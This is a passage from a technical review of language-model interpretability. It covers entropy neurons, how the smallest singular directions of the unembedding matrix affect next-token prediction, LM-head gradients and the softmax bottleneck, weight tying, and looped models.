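If entropy neurons depend on the normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made such models by replacing the variable divisor in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each step. The models' loss on filtered text from the Pile, a large public corpus, was only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model.

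They then held the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. This increased the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place also weakened the neurons considerably, so removing the normalization is not the only reason their effect disappeared. But the effect disappeared completely only in the model without LayerNorm, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

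The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034. (The paper gives the original gap as 0.0019 with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is presumably 0.019.) Baroni and colleagues think losing three neurons is too small a change to explain all of the overconfidence. Other components may also regulate confidence less well when their inputs are no longer normalized.

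In GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution, which holds LayerNorm's divisor fixed, missed the true direct effect of attention heads by about half of that effect's average size. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was zero. In GPT-2 Medium, the state at the first position normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between 300 and 500. The share of heads that sent at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%. Most attention sinks in GPT-2 can therefore work without a very long vector, although this doesn't show whether they still rely on the bottom band.

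### Two ways to measure a change

Cancedda found that removing the bottom band after the final layers increased the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size. Attention sinks can't explain this, because no attention heads remain after that point, and entropy neurons don't necessarily explain it either. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, preprint, November 2026) points this out and tests whether the band also affects the prediction directly.

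Xu measures a change to the final state in two ways. Let δₜ be the resulting change in the centred logit of token t, and let p and p′ be the predicted distributions before and after. The logit distance D and the prediction change K are

D = sum over tokens of δₜ²

K = KL(p ‖ p′) = sum over tokens of pₜ ln(pₜ / p′ₜ)

The difference between the two is easier to see when both are written as sums over pairs of tokens t and u. With V tokens in the vocabulary, and for small changes in the case of K,

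D = (1 / V) × sum over pairs of (δₜ − δᵤ)²

K ≈ ½ × sum over pairs of pₜ pᵤ (δₜ − δᵤ)²

Each squared term measures how much the odds between two tokens change. D gives every pair the same weight, and nearly all pairs in a real vocabulary are tokens the model would never choose in that context. K weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so only pairs of plausible tokens count.

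The toy model with three tokens illustrates this. Its state was (1, 0.5), which gave A a probability of 73%, B 27% and C 0.1%. The matrix amplifies the first axis more than the second. Here are two ways of moving the state by a length of 1:

| New state | Logits of A, B and C | D | K | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 1.5, 2.5, −4 | 2 | 0.46 | B |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 24 | 0.36 | A |

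Moving along the second axis changes the logits by a twelfth as much in squared distance as moving along the first, yet it reverses the choice between A and B and changes the distribution more. Moving along the first axis leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. It changes the prediction by 0.36 because it raises C's probability from 0.1% to 31%. The approximation for small changes gives only 0.02 because it weights C by its original probability.

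A direction gets a small singular value when the vocabulary as a whole varies little along it. A few plausible tokens can still differ along it, as A and B do here.

### The bottom band in ten models

Xu ran the test on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter base models of Qwen3. In these models, "barely read" is an exaggeration for most of the bottom band. The average squared singular value in the band is 31–41% of the average over all directions, so a step in the band typically still moves the logits more than half as far as a step of the same length in a random direction. Only the Qwen models have any directions in the band with singular values near zero, and they have only a few.

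Xu ran each model on 1,536 web texts of 128 tokens to predict the next token. Xu used 512 of the texts to compute an average state. In the other 1,024, Xu replaced the final state's component in the bottom band with the same component of the average state. As a control, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces, each with as many directions as the bottom band, and rescaled each random change to the length of the bottom-band change. Xu kept the divisor of the final normalization fixed throughout, so the mechanism of entropy neurons can't explain any effect on the prediction.

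In all ten models, the bottom-band change moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it affected the prediction and the loss several times as much. It replaced the most probable token in 25–48% of texts, compared with 10–29% for random changes. When Xu let the divisor vary as it does in the real model, the bottom-band change still altered the prediction more and produced a higher loss than the random changes in every model.

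Xu also compared all twenty bands by their prediction change per unit of logit distance, using the approximation for small changes. For most bands, this ratio was within a factor of two of the value for random subspaces. It rose steeply only in the last few bands, reaching 12 to 38 times the random value in the bottom band. A small singular value doesn't produce a high ratio by itself, because for a single singular direction it multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally and cancels out.

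However, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band in nine of the ten models (by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, compared with 0.17 to 1.23 nats), so the bottom band is not the most important one overall. The top band has this effect because it changes the logits a lot.

The effect of the bottom band is also uneven across texts. In the median text, the bottom-band change raised the loss little or no more than a random change of the same length. The tenth of texts with the largest excess over the random change accounted for 63–115% of the total excess. (A figure above 100% means the remaining texts had a negative total excess.) The average therefore overstates the effect in a typical text and understates it in the texts where the band matters most.

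### What separates the leading candidates

Xu explains the uneven effect by the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens, w₁ − w₂. If P projects onto the bottom band, the share of this difference that lies in the band is

share = |P(w₁ − w₂)|² / |w₁ − w₂|²

In the toy model, the second axis holds all of the difference between A and B, although it accounts for only 8% of the sum of the squared singular values. In a real model, a random direction would have on average 5% of its squared length in the band. The leading pair's share was several times as large, and the share for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary was below 5%. The band had an excess effect on the loss only in texts where the leading pair's share exceeded about 5%.

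Much of this share is not specific to the context. When two tokens are drawn according to how often the model predicts them, the share of their difference that lies in the band is 7 to 11 times as high as for two tokens drawn uniformly. For the two leading candidates in a given text, the share is only 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as for tokens drawn by prediction frequency. The band seems to separate commonly predicted tokens in general, and the candidates in a particular context somewhat more.

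An output subspace built from the leading singular directions without the bottom band therefore omits 5% of the directions but a much larger share of what decides between the top two candidates. Xu found that this share was 18–28% on web text after 8 or 32 tokens, and in two instruction-tuned models.

To test this explanation, Xu varied the softmax temperature, the number that divides all logits before the model computes probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, so K gives more weight to pairs of implausible tokens and behaves more like D. If the band matters because it separates the few plausible candidates, its advantage over random changes should disappear as the temperature rises. Changes in the band affected the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes at a temperature of 0.5, but 0.09 to 0.30 times as much at a temperature of 8, which is almost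 exactly the ratio of the logit distances.

Xu also tested whether content in the band can shift a model from one candidate token to another. For each text, Xu took the bottom-band component from a second text, chosen so that the model's top prediction for it was the runner-up for the first. In nine of the ten models, inserting this component closed a median of 15–54% of the gap between the two texts in the log-odds of those two tokens, beyond what random replacements of the same length achieved. The result for Qwen3-8B was not statistically clear.

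The transfer was no larger than expected from the band's share of the difference between the two leading candidates' vectors. The band therefore contains some of the information that separates the candidates, roughly in proportion to that share, but the experiment gives no sign that this information is concentrated there.

### Removing directions to compress the LM head

The distinction between D and K is useful in compression. A common way to compress a matrix is to delete the directions with the smallest singular values, because this changes the matrix least. Xu removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the directions of the unembedding matrix, replaced their contribution with its average, and measured the loss without retraining.

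In every model and at every size, deleting the smallest singular directions increased the loss more than deleting random directions. When 20% of the directions were deleted, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats. Xu then used the 512 texts set aside earlier to estimate how much removing each of the same singular directions would change the prediction, and deleted those with the smallest estimated effect. Deleting 10% or 20% of the directions this way raised the loss less than random deletion in all ten models.

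A method that ignores the tokens' probabilities did even better in most models. It removes the subspace whose removal changes the logits least for states that actually occur, instead of treating all directions as equally common. At the 20% level, about half of what it removed came from the four lowest bands. The large loss therefore comes from ranking directions by their singular values alone, and parts of the bottom bands are safe to remove.

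### Could the result come from the method?

States vary more in the bottom band than in the middle bands, which could inflate the bottom band's effect, so Xu compares changes of equal length. High variance alone doesn't explain the result. When Xu replaced the state's component along the directions in which states vary most, the prediction changed 0.4 to 2.5 times as much per unit of logit distance as it did for random subspaces, compared with 12 to 38 times for the bottom band.

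In the Qwen models, the few directions with singular values near zero accounted for about 40% of the squared length of the bottom-band change. They have almost no direct effect on the logits, so including them understates the effect of the rest of the band. Excluding them raised the prediction change from about 4 to about 8 times that of random changes.

This helps reconcile Xu's results with those of Stolfo and colleagues. A bottom band can include some directions that the LM head hardly reads and others that it reads weakly but that separate plausible tokens. Entropy neurons can change the state's length along the first kind without moving the logits. Xu found no near-zero singular values in Pythia, which may be why its entropy neurons act less through the normalization and more through the logits.

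The result also held on code and at other positions in the text, except for Qwen3-8B after only eight tokens of code. However, replacing part of a state with an average can produce a combination that never occurs naturally, and comparing against random changes of the same length doesn't remove this problem.

### Why other studies find little effect

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the same part of the spectrum. It divides the final state into a "semantic" part, which determines the next token, and a "reasoning" part, which contains the model's intermediate thinking and has almost no influence on the output. In practice, the reasoning part is whatever lies along the bottom 5% of the singular directions of the unembedding matrix.

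They support this division by deleting the bottom directions in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, which left the models' answer tokens at the top of the ranking. They also trained a small neural network to detect false answers from the bottom-band component alone. On one set of questions with Qwen, it scored 84.0% on a scale where 50% is chance. When it was given the same number of randomly chosen singular directions instead, it scored 67.6%.

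The detector shows that the band contains information about whether an answer is correct, but that information need not be reasoning. Entropy neurons write signals about the model's confidence into unread directions, and the band also holds part of what separates the leading candidates. Both could help identify answers the model is unsure of. Hu and colleagues base the link to reasoning mainly on an analogy with people, who think before they speak, and on the assumption that a direction with a small singular value has little influence on the prediction.

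The removal test is harder to reconcile with Xu's results, so Xu repeated it on web text with Llama-3.1-8B, using Hu and colleagues' definition of the directions. After the removal, the original top token stayed first in 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. Both studies measured token rankings in this test, so the difference must come partly from the prompts or the way each study scores them.

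Hu and colleagues asked the model short factual questions and scored the tokens it generated. Once an answer has begun, its remaining tokens are often easy to predict, so the leading token may be far enough ahead to stay first after the removal. In Xu's web texts, however, several continuations are often plausible.

A ranking also doesn't show changes in confidence. If the top token's probability falls from 95% to 55%, the token still ranks first, but the loss rises by 0.55 nats when that token is correct. Xu found the largest excess loss in texts where the model had been most certain, so a confident prediction may change considerably even if its top token stays the same.

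In the Qwen3 base models, deleting the bottom directions can look either less or more damaging than a random deletion, depending on the measure. The bottom directions, as Hu and colleagues define them, hold 47% of the normalized state's squared length in the smaller model and 69% in the larger one, so deleting them changes the state drastically, as does a random deletion of the same length. The original top token stayed first in 15–16% of texts after the bottom directions were deleted and in 5–13% after random deletions, which makes the bottom directions look less important. But in Qwen3-8B, the original top token dropped to a median rank of 37,732 without the bottom directions, compared with 1,110 after random deletions.

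*Calibration across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) studies calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. According to Xu, the paper found that removing the smallest 5–15% of singular values hardly changed accuracy on its tasks. Here too, accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable. A model could keep almost all its answers and still assign them very different probabilities, which would affect its calibration and loss. In Xu's own test on web text, however, replacing the bottom band reduced next-token accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points, so the choice of task probably matters as well.

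Measuring the KL divergence, the loss and the ranking together on the question-answering prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Removing the near-zero directions and the rest of the band separately would also help, because a detector that relies on the near-zero directions would be using information that has almost no direct effect on the logits. Neither Xu nor Hu and colleagues tested base models with more than about 8 billion parameters, and Xu tested instruction-tuned models on plain web text without the usual chat format. It is unknown whether the bottom band plays the same role in a large model during a long conversation.

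## Why does training align the late layers with the LM head, and what changes the pattern?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the next-token loss. At the input of the LM head, the direction that lowers this loss fastest has a simple form. This direction explains what the last block has to do, but not why the earlier blocks mostly write something else.

### The gradient at the LM head's input

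Let x = γ ⊙ n be the vector that the LM head multiplies, and y the correct next token. In terms of the logits, the loss −ln p(y) is

loss = ln(sum over all tokens u of exp(logit(u))) − logit(y)

If the logit of a token v rises slightly, the first term rises at the rate p(v). For the correct token, the second term changes this rate to p(y) − 1. Since each logit is the dot product of x with wᵥ, the gradient at x is

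g = (sum over all tokens v of p(v) wᵥ) − w_y

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to x, the LM head's input, is the probability-weighted average of all unembedding vectors minus the correct token's vector. Gradient descent therefore moves x towards the correct token's vector and away from the average. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) starts from the same formula.

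In the toy model with three tokens, the state (1, 0.5) gave A a probability of 73%, B 27% and C 0.1%. The direction in which the loss falls fastest depends on which token comes next:

| Correct token | Direction of fastest fall |
|---|---|
| A | (0.007, 0.54) |
| B | (0.007, −1.46) |
| C | (−5.99, −0.46) |

If A or B comes next, nearly all of the push is along the second axis, which the matrix amplifies least. If A follows such contexts 73% of the time and B 27%, the two pushes cancel on average, so the state stays where it is.

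Because the probabilities add up to one, the gradient is also a weighted sum of differences:

g = sum over all tokens v of p(v) (wᵥ − w_y)

Any component shared by all unembedding vectors cancels out of the loss gradient with respect to the final state, just as it cancels out of the softmax. A token with negligible probability contributes almost nothing to this gradient unless it is the correct one.

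The final normalization changes the gradient before it reaches the final state h. With RMSNorm, if σ is the root mean square of h, the gradient at h is

(γ ⊙ g, minus its component along h) / σ

The gradient has no component along h because lengthening the whole state doesn't change the prediction. Dividing by σ makes the gradient smaller for a longer state.

### How residual connections carry the gradient back

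Suppose an earlier block adds a slightly different vector to the residual stream. The final state changes by the same amount, plus any changes in what later blocks add in response. Let g_h be the gradient at the final state, and J₁ and J₂ the matrices of derivatives of two later blocks' outputs with respect to their inputs. At a single position, the gradient at the earlier block's output is then

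(I + J₁ᵀ)(I + J₂ᵀ) g_h = g_h + J₁ᵀg_h + J₂ᵀg_h + J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀg_h

The first term is an unchanged copy of g_h, which the residual connections carry to every block. Each of the other terms corresponds to a route through one or more later blocks. Each later block doubles the number of terms, so an MLP block followed by ten more layers, which contain 20 attention and MLP blocks, has about a million terms. Attention also adds terms from the losses at later positions, because heads there can read the block's output.

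The last MLP block has only the first term, because no later block can transform its output and no attention head can move it to another position. The block can therefore lower the loss only by writing along directions that the LM head reads or by changing the state's length.

Everything so far follows from the chain rule, but we can only conjecture why earlier blocks write so little that the LM head can read. They receive the same copy of g_h, so the loss favours readable output from them too. One plausible reason is that they don't yet have the information needed to predict the token. Another is that later blocks and later positions also use the state, and an early guess along the output directions might interfere with that use. The derivation doesn't determine how many layers prepare the output either. In Qwen2.5, that number stayed about the same as models got deeper.

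Training also changes the LM head. The loss gradient for each unembedding vector is p(v)x, or (p(y) − 1)x for the correct token, where x is the final state. Training therefore moves the correct token's vector and the state towards each other. They can align anywhere in the space, which is why He and colleagues found that a state from early in Pythia-1B's training favoured the right verb when read with the final unembedding matrix, but not with the matrix from the same point in training.

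Measurements of individual layers fit the derivation. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks the directions of learned features through the training of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. Features in layers 4 and 17 (counting from 0) moved away from the unembedding's directions, while those in layer 23, the last, moved towards them. The paper's text describes layer 11 as stable, but its figure caption lists it among the layers that moved away. The last layer's features also moved towards the unembedding in Pythia-160M.

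*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found alignment in much smaller transformers, trained on modular arithmetic with a 128-dimensional residual stream. The 11 main directions the MLP writes to and the 11 the unembedding reads from had a mean principal-angle cosine of 0.885, while the value for random subspaces of that size would be below 0.3. The value was only 0.330 between the directions the MLP reads from and those it writes to, so the MLP moves information from one set of directions to another.

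### When the alignment forms

Ruscio and Thompson followed the matrices that write to the residual stream, in both attention and MLP blocks, through the training of Pythia-410M. Their output subspace consists of the 50 directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies most. For each matrix they calculated

relative subspace fraction = (share of the squared weights in the output subspace) / (k / d)

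This measure is projection strength computed on weights instead of states. A value of 1 is the chance level, which is 4.9% of the squared weights when k = 50 and d = 1,024.

The share of the write matrices' squared weights that lay in the output subspace started at chance and was still 1.05 times chance after 256 steps. It peaked at 2.52 times chance (about 12%) after 1,000 steps and declined to 1.30 times chance (about 6%) by the end of training, at step 143,000. The overlap between the output subspace and the 50 main directions of the gradients at the blocks' outputs peaked at the same time, at 0.242, five times the chance level. It later fell but stayed above chance.

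The output subspace also moved during this period. After 1,000 steps its overlap with the initial subspace was 0.149, and it changed little after that. Ruscio and Thompson found the same rise and fall when they measured weight changes against one fixed subspace, so the pattern didn't depend on this movement. Over training, the value fell from 1.30 to 1.03 in OLMo-2-1B and from about 1.6 to 1.2 in Amber-7B.

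These figures average over layers, so they show when the write matrices aligned with the output but not whether this happened more in the late layers than in the early ones. The late layers may also have kept writing predictions during the decline, because the output subspace contains only the directions that the unembedding amplifies most, and the differences between the leading candidates lie partly outside it.

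### Plausible and implausible tokens

Thrampoulidis (2024) and Zhao and colleagues (2024) developed a theory, for simplified models, of how the loss affects different tokens, and it suggests one reason for the decline. Suppose "cup" follows a certain context 60% of the time, "glass" follows it 40% of the time, and no other token ever does. The loss is lowest when the odds of "cup" against "glass" are 1.5 to 1, which requires a logit difference of 0.41. For any third token, no finite difference is best, because moving its logit further below the other two always lowers the loss, though by less and less. Training therefore settles the odds among plausible tokens at finite values and keeps lowering the logits of implausible tokens relative to the plausible ones.

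The theory predicts that the LM head will strongly amplify directions that separate plausible tokens from implausible ones. It should give much less amplification to directions that set the odds among plausible tokens. The toy matrix has this structure if A and B are plausible and C isn't, since it amplifies the first axis more than the second. The theory also predicts that contexts with the same plausible tokens will produce similar states, apart from the components that set the odds among those tokens.

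Xu's finding that small singular directions hold much of the difference between leading candidates fits the first prediction. The gradient formula also suggests that early in training, the vectors of many implausible tokens influence the gradient because those tokens still have noticeable probability. Once their probabilities are close to zero, the gradient would consist mostly of differences among plausible tokens, which would point less towards the leading singular directions. This would fit the decline in Pythia-410M, but it is an inference from two separate studies. Measuring how much the gradients late in training overlap with the bottom band would test it.

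A long context usually occurs only once in a corpus of real text, so only one token ever follows it. Taken literally, the theory implies that training would push every other token away without limit, including good alternatives. Models avoid this to the extent that they produce similar states for similar contexts, which pools the evidence from many continuations. The final normalization and weight decay also limit how large the logit differences can get.

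### What fine-tuning changes

Ruscio and Thompson then tested whether later training turns the write matrices towards the output again. They compared seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with fine-tuned versions, for a total of 14 pairs. Some versions had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and others also had preference training, which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

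The changes to the write matrices were only 1.10 times as concentrated in the output subspace as random changes would be. The clearest pattern was in the query and key matrices, which attention heads use to compute attention weights. Changes to these were 2.08 times as concentrated as random changes along the main directions of the states the matrices read.

To separate the effect of the objective from the effect of when it is applied, one experiment continued training the same late checkpoint of Pythia-410M, after a short warm-up, on ordinary text, example answers or preferences. The concentration of the write changes in the output subspace was 1.42 in all three branches. The paper concludes that the stage of training matters and the objective doesn't. The evidence for preference training is weaker, because that branch didn't learn the preferences reliably: its accuracy relative to the starting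 point was 46–55%, where 50% is chance. E5-Mistral-7B is also a counterexample. Further training turned it into a model for comparing texts, and the concentration of its write changes reached 1.71, so a late objective can turn the write matrices substantially towards the output.

Fine-tuning can change predictions without writing mainly to the leading output directions. When Ruscio and Thompson allowed only the write matrices to adapt, the loss on held-out example answers fell by 0.244 nats, compared with 0.248 when all matrices could adapt. The changes were only 1.14–1.15 times as concentrated in the output subspace as expected by chance.

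A more direct comparison comes from an editing experiment on Pythia-410M, which averaged the unembedding vectors of a set of target tokens and halved the write matrices' output along this direction in every layer. The direction had 48% of its squared length inside the output subspace and 52% outside. Removing only the inside part lowered the targets' log-probability by 3.0–3.6 nats but doubled or tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of its loss, on other text. Removing only the outside part lowered the targets' log-probability by 1.3–1.5 nats without measurably raising perplexity. The leading directions therefore strongly affect many tokens, while directions outside them can affect particular tokens more selectively.

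Ruscio and Thompson also report that middle-layer states in ordinary transformers have 15–16% of their squared length in the output subspace. The figure was about 1% for Mamba, a model without attention, and 1–3% for Dream, which generates text by diffusion. They take this to mean that the geometry is specific to how ordinary transformers are trained. But Mamba also learns by next-token prediction and uses residual connections, so these two factors alone can't explain the difference. The gradient argument doesn't predict the difference either, because it applies to the last block, not the middle ones.

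### The limit that the state's width sets on the logits

The late layers can't set each token's logit independently, because a few thousand numbers determine tens of thousands of logits. For example, in a one-dimensional state space with the unembedding vectors −1, 0 and 1, a state s gives the logits −s, 0 and s, so the middle token can never be the most likely one. In two dimensions, the three vectors can point in different directions, so that each token is the most likely one for some states.

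For a general statement, collect the final states of many contexts in a matrix H, with one row per context. The table of all their logits is then

L = H Wᵀ

If the state has d dimensions, this table has rank d at most, so every row is a combination of the same d patterns over the vocabulary. The softmax turns each row into log-probabilities by subtracting a single number from every entry in it, which raises the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities have a rank above d + 1, no setting of the weights can reproduce them exactly. Yang and colleagues proved this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, in 2018.

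However, *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that even a two-dimensional state can give the most likely token in every context its correct probability to any desired precision. The proof lets the state have any length, whereas the final normalization fixes its length. Adding a dimension that the LM head doesn't read restores this freedom, because that dimension can absorb the rest of the length, much as it does with entropy neurons. The paper also cites a proof by Basri and Jacobs (2026) that extends the result to the probabilities of several likely tokens. A narrow state therefore mainly limits how accurately the model can assign probabilities to less likely tokens.

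### Does the LM head also restrict learning?

Godey and Artzi argue that the same bottleneck harms training. The gradient with respect to the logits has one entry per vocabulary token, but the LM head reduces it to d dimensions during backpropagation. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, they found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm lies in directions that can't reach the final state.

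When the lost part of the gradient is 95–99% as long as the whole, the surviving part is 14–31% as long, not 1–5%, because squared lengths add up. This agrees with the cosines of 0.1–0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the gradient and its surviving part. A random subspace of the same size would keep roughly as much. In the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, it would keep 18% of the length. So the LM head neither selects against useful directions nor favours the main directions of the gradient, even though these hold much of the signal.

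It is harder to establish whether losing part of the gradient does any harm. For a given unembedding matrix, g is the exact gradient at the LM head's input. The missing part of the logit gradient describes changes to the logits that no change in the state could produce. Godey and Artzi show that moving the logits directly along their full gradient lowers the loss far more than moving them the same distance through the state, but no layer below the LM head can move the logits directly.

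Their main experiment therefore compares how fast models learn. They trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had six layers and a width of 4,096, but each LM head was a product of two matrices that gave it a different maximum rank, from 32 to 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with rank 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. Even increasing the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

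Reducing the LM head's rank limits both the predictions the model can express and the gradient it receives. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated these effects in very small models. One group kept a full-rank LM head and updated it normally, but passed a lower-rank gradient to the layers below. Another group had a low-rank LM head, as in the original experiment.

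| Model | Rank kept | Increase in loss, gradient only | Increase in loss, low-rank head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 32, bytes | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Width 32, bytes | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Width 32, bytes | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Width 96, word fragments | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting only the gradient did less damage in every case, and at half rank it accounted for less than half of the increase. The gap between low-rank and full heads therefore overstates the effect of the gradient. The experiment doesn't rule out that the ordinary LM head harms learning, because it removes directions that normally do reach the state. The larger of Murugan's models had 2.26 million parameters, about 900 times fewer than those of Godey and Artzi, so the proportions may differ in larger models.

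The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the state still trains the LM head. When Murugan removed this part from the LM head's updates, the smaller model's loss rose by 0.625, more than in any other test on that model. Much of the adaptation between the late layers and the LM head therefore comes from changes to the unembedding vectors.

Godey and Artzi also trained models on SpamLang, an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A small transformer can express the solution for any vocabulary size, but training increasingly failed as the vocabulary grew to 131,072 symbols. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each symbol in the training data. Murugan points out that each text repeats its symbol 64 times, so each symbol appears in only about five separate texts.

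To test whether this matters, Murugan trained a simple model to map each symbol to another, always with 128 training positions per symbol. Accuracy was 100% when the positions came from 128 separate texts and 26.6% when they came from two texts of 64 positions each. In another test, adding thousands of output tokens that never occurred in the text had no clear effect on the loss. The failure on SpamLang may therefore reflect too few examples per symbol. Both studies also tried to improve the training signal, for instance by sending errors back along additional routes, but neither found a method that reliably beat ordinary training.

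### Narrow and wide models

Width also seems to affect how the late states are arranged. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) introduced a measure called Subspace PGA. It tests whether the distances between a layer's states for different inputs agree better with the directions that the unembedding matrix reads than with random subspaces of the same size. A z-score gives the difference in standard deviations.

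Xu applied it to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. In all ten, some intermediate layers were clearly organized for prediction, with peak z-scores of 9 to 24. But in models with up to 1,024 dimensions, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even though the loss kept improving. In models with at least 2,048 dimensions, the late layers stayed aligned throughout.

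Xu traced the loss of alignment to a few dominant directions that moved away from those the unembedding matrix reads. Removing these directions restored the alignment, so the loss doesn't mean that the late states became less readable. A few large components can have this effect because distances depend mostly on the largest differences. If two states differ by 1 along directions that the LM head reads and by 10 along one that it doesn't, their distance is 10.05, so the readable difference hardly affects it.

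This also explains how the last layer's features in Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, can move towards the unembedding while the late states as a whole become less aligned with it. Individual features can become easier to read while a few unrelated components grow much larger.

Xu attributes the difference between narrow and wide models to a trade-off that limited capacity forces on the narrow ones. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the wider Pythia models also have more parameters. None of the Pythia models has a width between 1,024 and 2,048, so the data don't show whether the change is gradual. Xu has since replaced this version of the paper with a different study, the one on the smallest singular directions.

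### When embedding and unembedding share one matrix

Weight tying uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This saves parameters and means the network represents tokens with the same set of directions at its start and end, which might make intermediate states easier for the LM head to decode.

With tied weights, applying the LM head to the state before the first layer tends to favor the current token rather than the next one. Ignoring normalization, the embedding w_a of token a adds w_b · w_a to the logit of token b. For b = a this is the squared length of w_a, which is often larger than its dot product with any other token's vector. The contribution is also symmetric, so if the embedding of "United" raises the logit of "States", the embedding of "States" raises the logit of "United" by the same amount. Word order in real text isn't symmetric, so the layers have to correct this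 as well as the bias toward the current token. An untied model can learn many word pairs directly, because its embedding and LM head matrices can differ.

Training also updates a tied matrix through both of its uses. The embedding step produces gradients only for the vectors of tokens in the input, whereas the LM head produces a gradient for every token's vector at every position.

Tying the embedding and LM head matrices doesn't seem to be enough to make the middle layers readable. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B both tie them, but the logit lens works well before the last phase only in GPT-2. The two models differ in their training data, normalization and MLP blocks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tying. That would take two models trained in the same way except for the shared matrix. Godey and Artzi trained tied and untied models on SpamLang, where the correct output is the input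 token. They thought tying might make the solution easier to reach for that reason, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary text.

### Looped models as a test

If the late layers prepare the output because no later block can translate what they write, this preparation should happen in different layers when a model reuses its layers. In a looped model, the same weights produce states for another pass and, on the last pass, for whatever follows the loop. A coda runs only once, after the loop, so it could prepare the state for the LM head, and the repeated layers could then use other directions.

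Blayney and colleagues found this division in retrofitted models, which are ordinary trained models that later learn to loop. The layers that run once at the beginning handle the first stages, the repeated layers handle the middle stages on every pass, and the coda handles the final ones. The neuron counts in models with a coda are consistent with this division. But retrofitted models are a weak test of whether training changes which layers prepare the output, because they kept the stages of the original models. If the late layers of the original model became the coda, they had already learned to prepare the output before the model learned to loop.

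Ouro is more informative, because it was trained to loop from the start and has no coda. Its repeated layers go through a full sequence of stages on each pass, and the spread of their attention over earlier tokens has a profile similar to that of ordinary Llama models. The state becomes readable again towards the end of each pass, as the theory predicts for layers whose output sometimes goes directly to the LM head.

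Reused weights could produce this pattern even if training computed a loss only after the last pass, since a layer that writes readable output on the last pass will tend to do so on earlier ones. A loss after every pass would directly reward readable states on the earlier passes too. Training the same looped model with and without a coda, and with a loss only after the last pass, would distinguish these explanations.

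Other design choices also affect how the stages are arranged. Huginn-0125, another looped model, spreads attention over earlier tokens in a pattern unlike that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues compared it with. They attribute this to its repeated normalization of the residual stream, which prevents a few coordinates from growing very large. In three of the four looped models they studied, including Huginn-0125, the state after each layer settled to nearly the same value on every pass. This value differed between layers, so the state kept moving through the same cycle. Once the states had settled, a coda would receive almost the same state however many more passes the model made.

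## Does stronger projection show where the computation happens?

In the blog post's two small models, the state's projection onto the top output tokens rises towards the last layers. It is tempting to conclude that those layers compute the answer. The argument has three steps:

1. The state's projection onto an output subspace rises in the late layers.
2. The projection measures how far the state has committed to an output.
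3. So the late layers compute the output.

Choosing the tokens from the final output inflates the rise in step 1. Even if the rise is real, step 2 can fail in two ways. The model may compute its answer along directions outside the output subspace, or its answer may change within the subspace without changing the projection's strength. Step 3 also assumes that no earlier layer already determined the answer, at the same position or another one.

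### Two constructed cases

The toy model with three tokens can show both failures. For a late translation, give it a third dimension that the LM head doesn't read, so that the unembedding vectors are (2, 1, 0) for A, (2, −1, 0) for B and (−4, 0, 0) for C. The network has ten layers and no normalization. Its first layer chooses between A and B and records the choice as a number z along the third dimension, 1 for A and −1 for B. The next eight layers add nothing. The last layer adds (1, z/2, −z), which turns

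(0, 0, z) into (1, z/2, 0)

If z is 1, the three logits change from 0 to 2.5, 1.5 and −4, which gives A a probability of 73%. The share of the state's squared length in the output subspace, here the first two dimensions, rises from 0 to 100%. This whole rise happens in the last layer, even though the first layer determined that A would be favored.

The two-dimensional example can also illustrate a late decision. Suppose the state before the last layer is (1, 0.5) for every prompt, so A leads. An attention head in the last layer adds (0, −1) if the word "not" appears earlier in the text. The state then becomes (1, −0.5), and B leads with 73% probability.

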